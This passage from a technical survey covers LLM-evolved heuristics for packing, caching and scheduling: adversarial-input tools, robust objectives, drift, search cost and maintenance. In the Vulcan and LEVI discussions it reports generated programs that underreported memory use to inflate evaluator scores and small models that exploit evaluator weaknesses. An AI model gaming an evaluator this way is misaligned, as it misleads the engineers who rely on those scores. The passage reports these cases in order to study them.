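A network like MLGO's avoids many of these faults. It does the same multiplications and additions for every decision, so it can't run past the end of a list or take a thousand times longer on an unusual input. This is a real advantage over long evolved programs, because slowdowns and memory use accounted for 36 of the 49 weaknesses. A short scoring function like Borg's has the same advantage. Networks can still receive a missing or infinite input and return a meaningless score, so their outputs need the same check.

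### Tools that search for the worst inputs

Ordinary tests can miss a rare input that causes a large loss. In *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023) introduced MetaOpt, which searches for such inputs. They applied it to demand pinning, a rule Microsoft uses to route traffic between its data centers. The rule sends each small demand along its shortest path, then calculates the best routes for the large ones.

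Suppose 50 units of traffic have to go from A to C, 100 from A to B, and 100 from B to C. The links from A to B and from B to C can each carry 100 units, and a longer route from A to C can carry 50. Demand pinning sends the small demand through B, which leaves room for only 50 units of each large demand, so the network carries 150 units. If the small demand took the longer route, the network could carry all 250.

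To find such cases, a user describes both the rule and the best possible method in mathematical form. MetaOpt then has a solver look for the input *I* that makes this difference as large as possible:

gap = best result on *I* − rule's result on *I*

Namyar and colleagues found traffic on one large network that made demand pinning fall short by 33.9% of the network's capacity. They noticed that the rule did badly when small demands had long shortest paths, so they added a condition to pin a demand only if its shortest path was short. The gap shrank by a factor of 12.5. This is a good example of repairing readable code, because people could turn the pattern in the bad inputs into one more condition.

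One bad input doesn't show how common the problem is. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (2024) proposes a tool that would describe whole regions of bad inputs and the choices that cause the losses. In the paper's example, First Fit uses nine bins when eight are enough.

These tools need a mathematical description of the rule, which is hard to produce for every new program in a search. AIChilles needs only the code. It runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and uses separate AI agents to look for crashes, slowdowns, excessive memory use and worse decisions. It also counts how often each line runs and favors inputs that produce a new pattern of counts, to avoid finding the same fault repeatedly. On one task, the search took 2.4 hours of processor time and about $9 in language model fees.

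The comparison between old and new would also work for a network, but the line counts wouldn't, because a simple network runs the same lines for every input. A tester could instead track which hidden units are on. For small networks, the verifiers from the contest can also search for inputs that break a stated requirement.

### Adding hard inputs to the search

Once engineers have found bad inputs, they can add them to the evaluator and search again. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) does this for demand pinning. Its system, Robusta, uses MetaOpt to find hard inputs and divides them into regions. A language model compares the rule's routes with the best ones and suggests improvements. A search like FunSearch then evolves a separate rule for each region.

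On a network of 20 nodes, Robusta's worst gap was 0.5% of the original rule's, while FunSearch's was 14% of it. However, Karimi and colleagues searched for hard inputs only for the original rule, so the new rules could have weaknesses that those inputs don't expose. The improvement was smaller when they tried a rule from a smaller network on a 196-node network, where the worst gap fell from 46% to 27%.

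*RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) updates the hard inputs as the search continues. Every five rounds, it takes the current best packing rule and looks for the mix of item sizes on which that rule does worst. The mix can differ from the training items only by a set amount. RAISE then adds the new case to the evaluator and scores all the rules again.

The search then ranks the rules by their average performance over all the cases. Ranking them by their worst case would fit the goal better, but which rules survive could then depend on a single odd case.

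Liu, Figalli and colleagues tested the results on five unfamiliar kinds of item sizes. With 5,000 items and bins of 200 units, rules from four earlier systems used 3.3% to 4.8% extra bins on average, Best Fit used 1.95%, and RAISE's best rule used 1.67%. RAISE's small gain over Best Fit depends on how much the sizes can shift during the search, and two of the four settings produced rules that did worse than Best Fit.

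Rejecting weak programs can also remove most of the benefit of the search. When Zhou and colleagues gave a large penalty to every program in which AIChilles found a weakness, the gain over the human-written program fell from 19% to nothing on one task and from 49% to 3.9% on another. On the task with the experts, though, the final program scored higher with the penalty than without it. Warning the language model about the four kinds of weakness didn't prevent them.

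### A good score on the wrong objective

Hard inputs may not help if the score is the problem. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, evolved rules for choosing which requests to admit to a batch on an AI chip. Each request has a value and uses part of a fixed capacity. The rule must accept or reject each request without knowing how many more will arrive. The existing rule was first come, first served.

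When the search maximized the average result, it produced rules that turned down low-value requests and waited for better ones. These rules worked well on long streams of requests but badly on short ones, which often ended before the batch was full. c12 has a similar problem when too few items follow. The rules still did well on average because the gains on long streams outweighed the losses on short ones.

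The researchers' alternative, Tailor, compares the new rule with the old one on each stream and averages the worst 5% of the differences. Suppose a new rule gains 10 points on 95 streams and loses 50 on the other five. It gains 7 points on average, which looks good, but Tailor's score is a loss of 50. Here are the results on real request streams from Microsoft's Azure cloud:

| What the search optimized | Average gain | Streams with a loss | Average change on the worst 5% |
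|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the old rule | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Average, with RAISE's hard inputs | 35.5% | 7.4% | 8.6% worse |
| Cutoff for the worst 5% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% better |
| Average of the worst 5% (Tailor) | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | 6.0% better |
| No search (a human-designed rule) | 6.2% | None | 2.4% better |

RAISE's hard inputs didn't solve the problem because RAISE changed the values of the requests but not the length of the streams. Karimi and colleagues also added difficult real streams of different lengths, but the resulting rules lost on even more streams (10.4%). The evaluator still averaged across streams, so large gains on other streams could make up for those losses.

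Tailor's rules limit how many requests they reject early on. An engineer who understood the original rule could add such a limit by hand, but would have to know that short streams were the problem. Tailor's objective also reduces the average gain by more than half, so some operators might prefer to accept the occasional loss.

A network can learn the wrong objective in the same way, as MLGO's inlining network did when it slowed Chrome. Engineers can change the reward and retrain, or limit where the system uses the network, as Chrome's engineers did, but they can't fix the problem by editing one weight.

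### Sets of rules and fallbacks

If no single rule does well on everything, a system can keep several. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evolves a set of ten rules that make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose one rule wastes 1 bin on the first case and 9 on the second, while another wastes 8 and 2. Each wastes 5 on average, but a system that always picked the better rule would waste only 1.5. EoH-S scores the whole set by its best result on each case, and favors new rules that help on cases where the others do badly.

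With 10,000 items and bins of 200 units, the set used 0.14% extra bins, while Best Fit used 1.54%. The gains on standard packing benchmarks were smaller. On four of the five, the set's percentage of extra bins was only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower than the next-best set of rules.

These scores assume that the system picks the best of the ten rules for each case, but it can only identify that rule after packing all the items with every rule. The researchers leave automatic selection to future work. In traffic routing, Robusta could run several rules and use the best result, because the operator knows all the demands before choosing the routes. In online packing, the system has to place each item before it can identify the best rule.

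A simpler design uses one new rule and keeps the old one as a fallback. Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. Obvious signals include a crash, a meaningless score, or an input outside the range that the search or training covered. For a slow loss like c14's, the operator could simulate Best Fit on the same items and switch if the new rule used, say, 5% more bins. This would limit further losses but wouldn't recover the bins already in use.

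All of these guards also work for networks. Alibaba's scheduler already has one for when its prediction servers fail, and LLVM limits how much a file can grow from inlining. Neither would detect a network that made valid but poor decisions.

### One bad decision and its repair

This invented example uses the two toy scoring rules from the discussion of proofs. A data center installs larger machines, which have more free memory and run more jobs than the old ones. A new job could go to a machine with 64 GB free or one with 70 GB free, each running 40 jobs. The scheduler picks the machine with 64 GB free, which violates the requirement that more free memory should never lower a machine's score.

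First, suppose the scheduler uses the evolved program with 46 typed where 64 should be. It subtracts three points for each job, so the scores are:

64 GB: 2 × 64 − 120 = 8

70 GB: 70 + 46 − 120 = −4

The operator notices large jobs waiting although the new machines have plenty of free memory. An engineer replays the decision from the log, gets the same two scores, and sees that the second formula applies only above 64 GB. No machine in the search had that much free memory, so the 46 never affected a candidate's score. The engineer changes the 46 to 64, and the second machine's score rises to 14. The engineer then replays the older decisions, and any that didn't involve a machine with more than 64 GB free should be unchanged.

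Suppose the scheduler uses the small network instead. It scores the two machines −8 and −20, so it makes the same choice. The engineer can replay this decision too, but has to experiment to find the cause. Each extra GB of free memory lowers the score by two points. The engineer then tries fewer jobs and finds that this never happens with 20 or fewer. The engineer checks the training records and finds that no machine had run more than 20.

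The engineer adds a guard straight away. If any machine under consideration runs more than 20 jobs, the old rule ranks all the machines, since scores from two rules aren't comparable. The team then trains a new network on simulated machines with up to 60 jobs. Retraining can also change decisions about the old machines, so the team has to test those decisions again before removing the guard.

In a network this small, someone could find a bad weight by hand, but changing it would also affect the old machines' scores. In a network with a thousand weights, the error might not come from any single weight. With the code, the engineer can make a small repair and know which decisions it affects, though this wouldn't be true of a rule as opaque as c14.

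### What "predictable" can mean

Novikov and colleagues gave predictability as one reason for choosing code in Google's data centers. Predictability could mean that engineers know what the code will output, that its losses have a limit, or that it will keep performing well.

Code offers the first of these, since anyone with the inputs can calculate a short function's output by hand. Engineers can also calculate the output of a network with fixed weights in advance, but they need a computer to do it.

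A limit on losses needs a proof, a guard or extensive testing. Best Fit has a proven limit, but c14 has no published one. Tailor offers a weaker, statistical guarantee. It tests the finished rule on about 28,000 new workloads. If the results are good enough, it certifies with 99% confidence that the worst 5% of differences are an improvement on average. The overall average must then be an improvement too, since it can't be worse.

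Tailor certified 24 of 35 rules, including all five for packing virtual machines on real Azure data. It certified none of the five for a synthetic version of online packing with CPU and memory. The certificate covers only workloads like those in the test, and a certified rule can still perform badly on a single stream. Tailor only runs the two rules and compares their results, so certification doesn't depend on reading the code, and the same test could certify a neural policy.

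Neither code nor a network guarantees steady performance when the workload changes, as c14's results on unfamiliar items show.

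## Keeping the rule current as workloads change

An unchanged rule can become a poor fit as the jobs it handles change, so after release a team has to notice when the workload has drifted and decide how to respond. For an evolved heuristic, most of that work goes into the evaluator.

### What the team has to maintain

A team running an evolved heuristic maintains the program, the numbers in it, and the evaluator with its workload data, instead of a neural policy's weights, training data and input code. Borg's formula is one line long and has no tuned numbers, so there is very little code to maintain. But the simulator used to select it has to match Google's current machines, and the recorded jobs have to resemble the current ones.

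Suppose machines start running out of disk space, and an engineer wants to add disk to the formula. Writing the new terms takes a few minutes, but whether they save capacity depends on thousands of placements, each of which changes the room left for later jobs. Without an evaluator, the engineer could only install the new formula and watch, and normal variation between weeks could easily hide a gain or loss of 0.7%. An evaluator lets the engineer compare the two formulas in an afternoon, but only if the simulator models disks and the recorded jobs include their disk requests. If not, adding the disk model and the disk data is probably more work than changing the formula.

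Even a well-maintained evaluator usually trades some accuracy for speed. *Vulcan* explains that testing one candidate on a real system can take hours, and a search needs hundreds of tests. Its cache searches therefore scored each rule on only the first million requests of a recording, and its searches for cheap cloud machines used 5% of the available cases. As the system changes, someone has to check that these shortcuts still rank good candidates above bad ones.

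Each new search can also introduce new exploits and bugs. When the language model could edit the whole cache program, several rules in *Vulcan*, including the top scorer, reported 16 bytes of record-keeping per item but used up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported figure, so it let the cache hold more than its capacity, which inflated the scores. In a separate trial, a coding agent wrote ten cache rules. Four changed counters they were only supposed to read, and one had a memory bug the tests never triggered.

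### Three responses to drift

**Editing by hand.** c12 avoids gaps of 8 to 21 units because the smallest item is 20. If the smallest item became 30, gaps of 22 to 29 would be useless too, and an engineer who knew this could change the 21 to 29. The edit is tiny, and a reviewer can see why it should help. It's less obvious whether c12 should still accept gaps of up to 7, so the engineer would need to run the evaluator to decide. c14 avoids similar gaps, but it can't be edited the same way because the number 21 doesn't appear in its code.

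A tuning program can try thousands of values for a rule's constants without a language model, and the reviewer only has to compare the old numbers with the new ones. But retuning can't help much if the rule's structure no longer fits the workload. When Sim and colleagues tried retuning, the best improvement was under 1% and c12 got worse. Retuning is safest when people know what each constant does. Herrmann and Pallez's packing rule has two settings that can both be calculated from the size of the smallest item, so a short program could update them every night with no new code to review.

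Running the search again, the closest equivalent to retraining a network, can change the rule's structure and use information that the old rule ignored. However, Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that repeating an experiment can give different results, so the team may get an unfamiliar program and have to test and review it from the beginning. Starting the search from the current rule might keep more of the code familiar.

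### The price of a new search

Searching again for a new heuristic was expensive in 2023. Sim and colleagues cite an estimate that one FunSearch experiment cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud and used 250 to 500 kWh of electricity.

In March 2026, Tanveer's blog post *LEVI* described a search framework roughly three to seven times cheaper than earlier ones. LEVI sends about 90% of its requests to a small language model, which makes local changes such as adjusting a number. Occasionally, a larger model receives good programs of several kinds and proposes a new kind. LEVI also sorts programs by features such as the number of loops and the results on individual test cases, and keeps only the best of each kind so that near copies from the small model don't fill the database.

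Tanveer's *LEVI* (2026), which followed in May, lists the budgets for seven problems from computer systems research. LEVI spent $4.50 on each of six problems and $12.50 on the other, or $39.50 in total. The earlier frameworks had budgets of $15 to $30 per problem, or $140 in total, and LEVI outscored all of them on six of the seven problems. The saving on the $12.50 problem was below the headline range because the earlier budget was only $20.

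Much of the saving comes from using a cheaper model, but LEVI's design also seems to help. When LEVI and two earlier frameworks used the same small model and the same number of successful evaluations, LEVI scored highest on both problems tested.

These budgets don't include the engineers' time. Tanveer also warns that small models are more likely to exploit weaknesses in the evaluator, and that cheap requests don't help much when each evaluation takes an hour. AI-Propeller's search, for example, needed 2.7 days of tests on real processors, and a cheaper language model wouldn't have shortened them. As language models get cheaper, evaluation therefore makes up more of the total cost.

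A search can still pay for itself quickly. *Vulcan* reports spending $11 to search for a rule for using cheap cloud machines. In simulation, the rule saved an average of $2.81 more per job than the best rule from an earlier search method, so four jobs would cover the cost.

### A rule for each setting

At these prices, a company could run many searches. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) argue in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* that engineers should stop looking for one rule that works everywhere and instead generate a separate rule for each combination of workload, hardware and goal.

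The PolicySmith system needs a template for the code, an evaluator, and a checker that rejects forbidden code. In the main test, a language model wrote the function that scores items in a cache, and the cache evicted the item with the lowest score. The search started from two simple rules: evict the item unused for longest, and evict the item used least often. In each of 20 rounds, the model received the two best rules so far and wrote 25 more. The evaluator replayed storage requests recorded on a single machine. One search took 5.5 hours of processor time, and eight searches cost about $7 in language model fees.

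Each of the eight resulting rules matched or beat 14 existing ones on the recording used in its search, but results varied on other recordings. One rule beat all the existing rules on 48% of the recordings in its collection, while another did so on only 14%. In a second collection, the range was 21% to 64%. A rule made for one machine can therefore suit many others, so a company would have fewer rules to maintain.

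Dwivedula and colleagues also calculated how much a system would improve on a simple baseline if it always picked the best rule for each recording. Adding the eight new rules to the existing ones increased that improvement by 2%. Full specialization might gain more, since eight new rules for 119 recordings is far fewer than one each.

*Vulcan*, from the same group, comes closer to testing this. It generated a separate rule for each of 32 cache settings, then tested each rule on the whole recording instead of only the part used in the search. The new rule beat all nine existing rules in only two settings, though it was among the top three in 13. It could still do much better than a poorly chosen rule. On one recording from Twitter, it missed 35.4% of requests, while SIEVE, a human-designed rule, missed 73.4%. But a company could also run the nine existing rules in the simulator and choose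 the best for each cache. In most of the 32 settings, that would have worked at least as well as the new rule. A company might still avoid LRB, an existing rule that uses a trained model, because it took 27 times as long to run as the new rules.

The other difficulty is knowing when a setting has changed enough to need a new rule. Replacing hard disks with faster solid-state drives is an obvious change, but a web cache's traffic can shift gradually over a day. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that a monitor could start a new search when performance drops, while the old rule keeps running. Over time, the searches would build a library of rules to choose from. The researchers didn't build such a monitor, and *Vulcan* still lists what should trigger a new search as future work.

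### Rewriting a policy while it runs

*AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and runs the search continuously. The system manages groups of chips that answer requests to large language models. Its policy consists of one function that decides when to make a new plan and another that decides which chips run which model and which requests they handle.

The system has two parts. The first runs the current policy and records recent requests and available chips. The second searches for a better policy, using a simulator that replays a snapshot of that record. When it finds one, it saves the new code to a shared location, and the first part loads the code at its next check, within seconds. Requests continue during both the search and the update.

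Making a new plan has costs of its own. The chips keep using the old plan while the policy works out a new one, and they run less efficiently during the switch. For each policy, the simulator adds up the time spent in these stages. Jiang and colleagues give this example, with times in seconds:

| Policy | New plans | Waiting on the old plan | Switching | Running the new plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
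| Current | 2 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 25.2 | 44.8 |
| Variant A | 5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 24.0 | 33.5 |
| Variant B | 1 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 50.0 |

Variant B's plan is the best once it is running, but Variant B takes so long to reach it that the variant finishes last. The language model receives this breakdown along with the total, so it can try more policies that make quick, frequent changes.

Jiang and colleagues compared Autopoiesis with three existing systems, each designed for a different kind of change:

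| Existing system | What the test varied | Average time saved | Most time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistServe | Requests, on 32 identical chips | 27% | 31% |
| HexGen | Requests, on 64 chips of four types | 30% | 33% |
| SpotServe | Number of available chips, from 24 to 64 | 44% | 53% |

The overall average was 34%. A search from scratch took less than 10 minutes. In most cases, starting from the previous search's best policies cut the search time by an average of 79%, but it didn't help when conditions had changed a lot.

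These gains are much larger than the cache gains, but they don't all come from rewriting the policy continuously. HexGen often spent over 300 seconds on planning, and the evolved policy cut planning time by up to 92%. A single search before release might have achieved much of that reduction. In the SpotServe test, chips join and leave on a schedule that lasts two minutes, so a search that takes several minutes could finish after the conditions it was meant for had passed.

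The length of the snapshot matters too. Jiang and colleagues warn that a short snapshot can produce a policy fitted to a brief fluctuation, while a long one can produce a policy for average conditions that rarely occur.

### When people stop reading the rules

Tanveer suggests that cheap searches could allow rules to be regenerated every night in systems other than caches. If a company did the same for 32 caches, and an engineer needed 20 minutes to review each rule, the reviews would take more than ten and a half hours a day. Twenty minutes may be optimistic, since the two cache rules that *Vulcan* prints in simplified form are 29 and 50 lines long in full. Autopoiesis leaves even less time for review because it installs a better policy without waiting for a person to approve it.

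*Vulcan* calls manual review "impractical" at this scale and replaces part of it with a restricted programming language, Anvil. An Anvil program can't access memory directly, call itself, or loop forever. Any valid Anvil program will therefore finish without corrupting memory, provided the outside functions it calls are also safe. The restrictions do little harm to performance. On one scheduling task, the Anvil rule saved 1.7 times as much as a rule from an unrestricted search, and on a harder version of the task it saved about 7% less.

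Dwivedula and colleagues used a similar check for rules that control how fast Linux sends data over a network. They used Linux's built-in verifier for small programs that run inside its kernel. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed at the first attempt and another 19 passed after the language model saw the error messages. One of the most common faults the verifier found, without anyone reading the code, was a missing check for division by zero, which is also a possible problem in Borg's published formula.

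But these checks cover crashes and forbidden operations, and a rule that put every item in its own bin could pass them all. To catch such a rule, the company needs tests on new workloads or a statistical guarantee like Tailor's, and both work just as well for a neural policy. If nobody reads the code before release, the heuristic loses much of its claimed advantage in interpretability and predictability.

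The code still takes little compute to run, and an engineer can still read a rule after it causes trouble. For that, the system has to save every version and record when each one was in use, because the rule responsible for a slowdown may have been replaced by the time someone investigates. *Vulcan* also points out that its rules all use the same template, so a reviewer at least knows which inputs to expect and what the output means.

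How much review a company should give up depends on what it gains. For the caches in *Vulcan*, nightly regeneration looks hard to justify, since existing rules usually did as well. A 34% saving on expensive AI chips is much more tempting. A library of rules could be a reasonable compromise. Engineers would review each rule once, before adding it, and the system would switch only among approved rules as conditions changed. The drawback is that these rules would fit current conditions less closely than Autopoiesis would.

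### Who can explain the numbers

PolicySmith's best rule for one collection has 18 numbers in about 20 lines. For example, it divides the time since an item's last use by 300 and subtracts the result from the score. Nobody can explain why it uses 300 rather than 200, just as nobody can explain the steel program's 70% threshold.

If the team kept the search log, it may show which candidate introduced the 300 and how the score changed. But the language model can change several numbers and add a line in one step, in which case the log doesn't show which change helped. The engineer can rerun the evaluator with a different number, but comparing the result with the original score requires the original workload data and evaluator version.

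Another line in the same rule is harder to deal with. Dwivedula and colleagues describe it as penalizing old items, but the printed code compares the time of an item's last use with a percentile of ages. This seems to compare a date with a duration, unless the program stores ages in an unusual way. Because no person wrote the line, the engineer can't ask whether it was a mistake and can only delete it and see whether the score falls. If the score does fall, the line was helping even though it looks wrong.

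*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of programmers' discussions, distinguishes the loss of shared understanding of code from "intent debt," the loss of the reasons behind a design. An evolved number may never have had a reason beyond its score. The study recommends that reviewers ask whoever submits a change to explain its reasoning and assumptions. An engineer submitting an evolved rule can't explain why it uses 300, but can explain what the evaluator measured, which workloads it used and what it left out. Dwivedula and colleagues expect the programmer to become a "supervisor of synthesis." The team that maintains the evaluator is therefore the natural owner of the rule.

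### Evidence on maintaining machine-written code

The best experiment so far found no clear difference between extending code written with AI help and extending code written without it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) had 151 participants, 95% of them professionals. Some added a feature to a web application, either with or without an AI assistant, and others then extended that code without AI. Those who extended AI-assisted code took about as long as those who extended the rest, and their code was of similar quality.

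That result doesn't transfer easily to evolved heuristics. The original programmers worked alongside the AI and knew what the feature was for, and the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. A newcomer can also test a web application's visible behavior, whereas trying a scoring function a few times won't show an engineer whether it packs well.

Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, tracked 508 files that AI agents wrote on their own and 508 that people wrote, in 100 popular public projects. In the first month, the agents' files changed about half as often as the human-written ones. Bug fixes made up 12% of the changes to the agents' files and 17% of the changes to the human-written files. People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files.

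Fewer changes could mean the code was good, but Sawada and colleagues caution that programmers may also avoid files they find hard to understand, or that some of the files may see little use. An evolved rule that nobody has touched for two years may be unchanged for any of these reasons.

Interviews suggest that some teams put off understanding machine-written code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) calls it "comprehension debt" when a team accepts code before anyone can explain or safely change it. One programmer described giving bugs back to the AI to fix, then running tests to check that everything else still worked. With an evolved heuristic, those tests can catch a crash, but the team needs the evaluator to find out whether the repaired rule still makes good decisions.

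A short heuristic is easier to replace than the code in these studies because it is usually one function with a few inputs, so an engineer can swap it out without disturbing the rest of the system. How well the engineer has to understand it depends on the task. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) defines cognitive debt as too little understanding for a specific task. By that definition, an engineer who understands Borg's formula well enough to guard against a request for zero CPUs could still have cognitive debt when adding disk space to it.

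There is little long-term evidence even for ordinary software. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) notes that existing research mostly measures the quality of AI-written code at one point in time, and that little of it examines how problems build up over several releases. There is even less evidence for evolved heuristics. A useful experiment would give engineers an evolved scoring function, its evaluator and a changed workload, then measure how long they took to repair the function and how well the repaired version performed.
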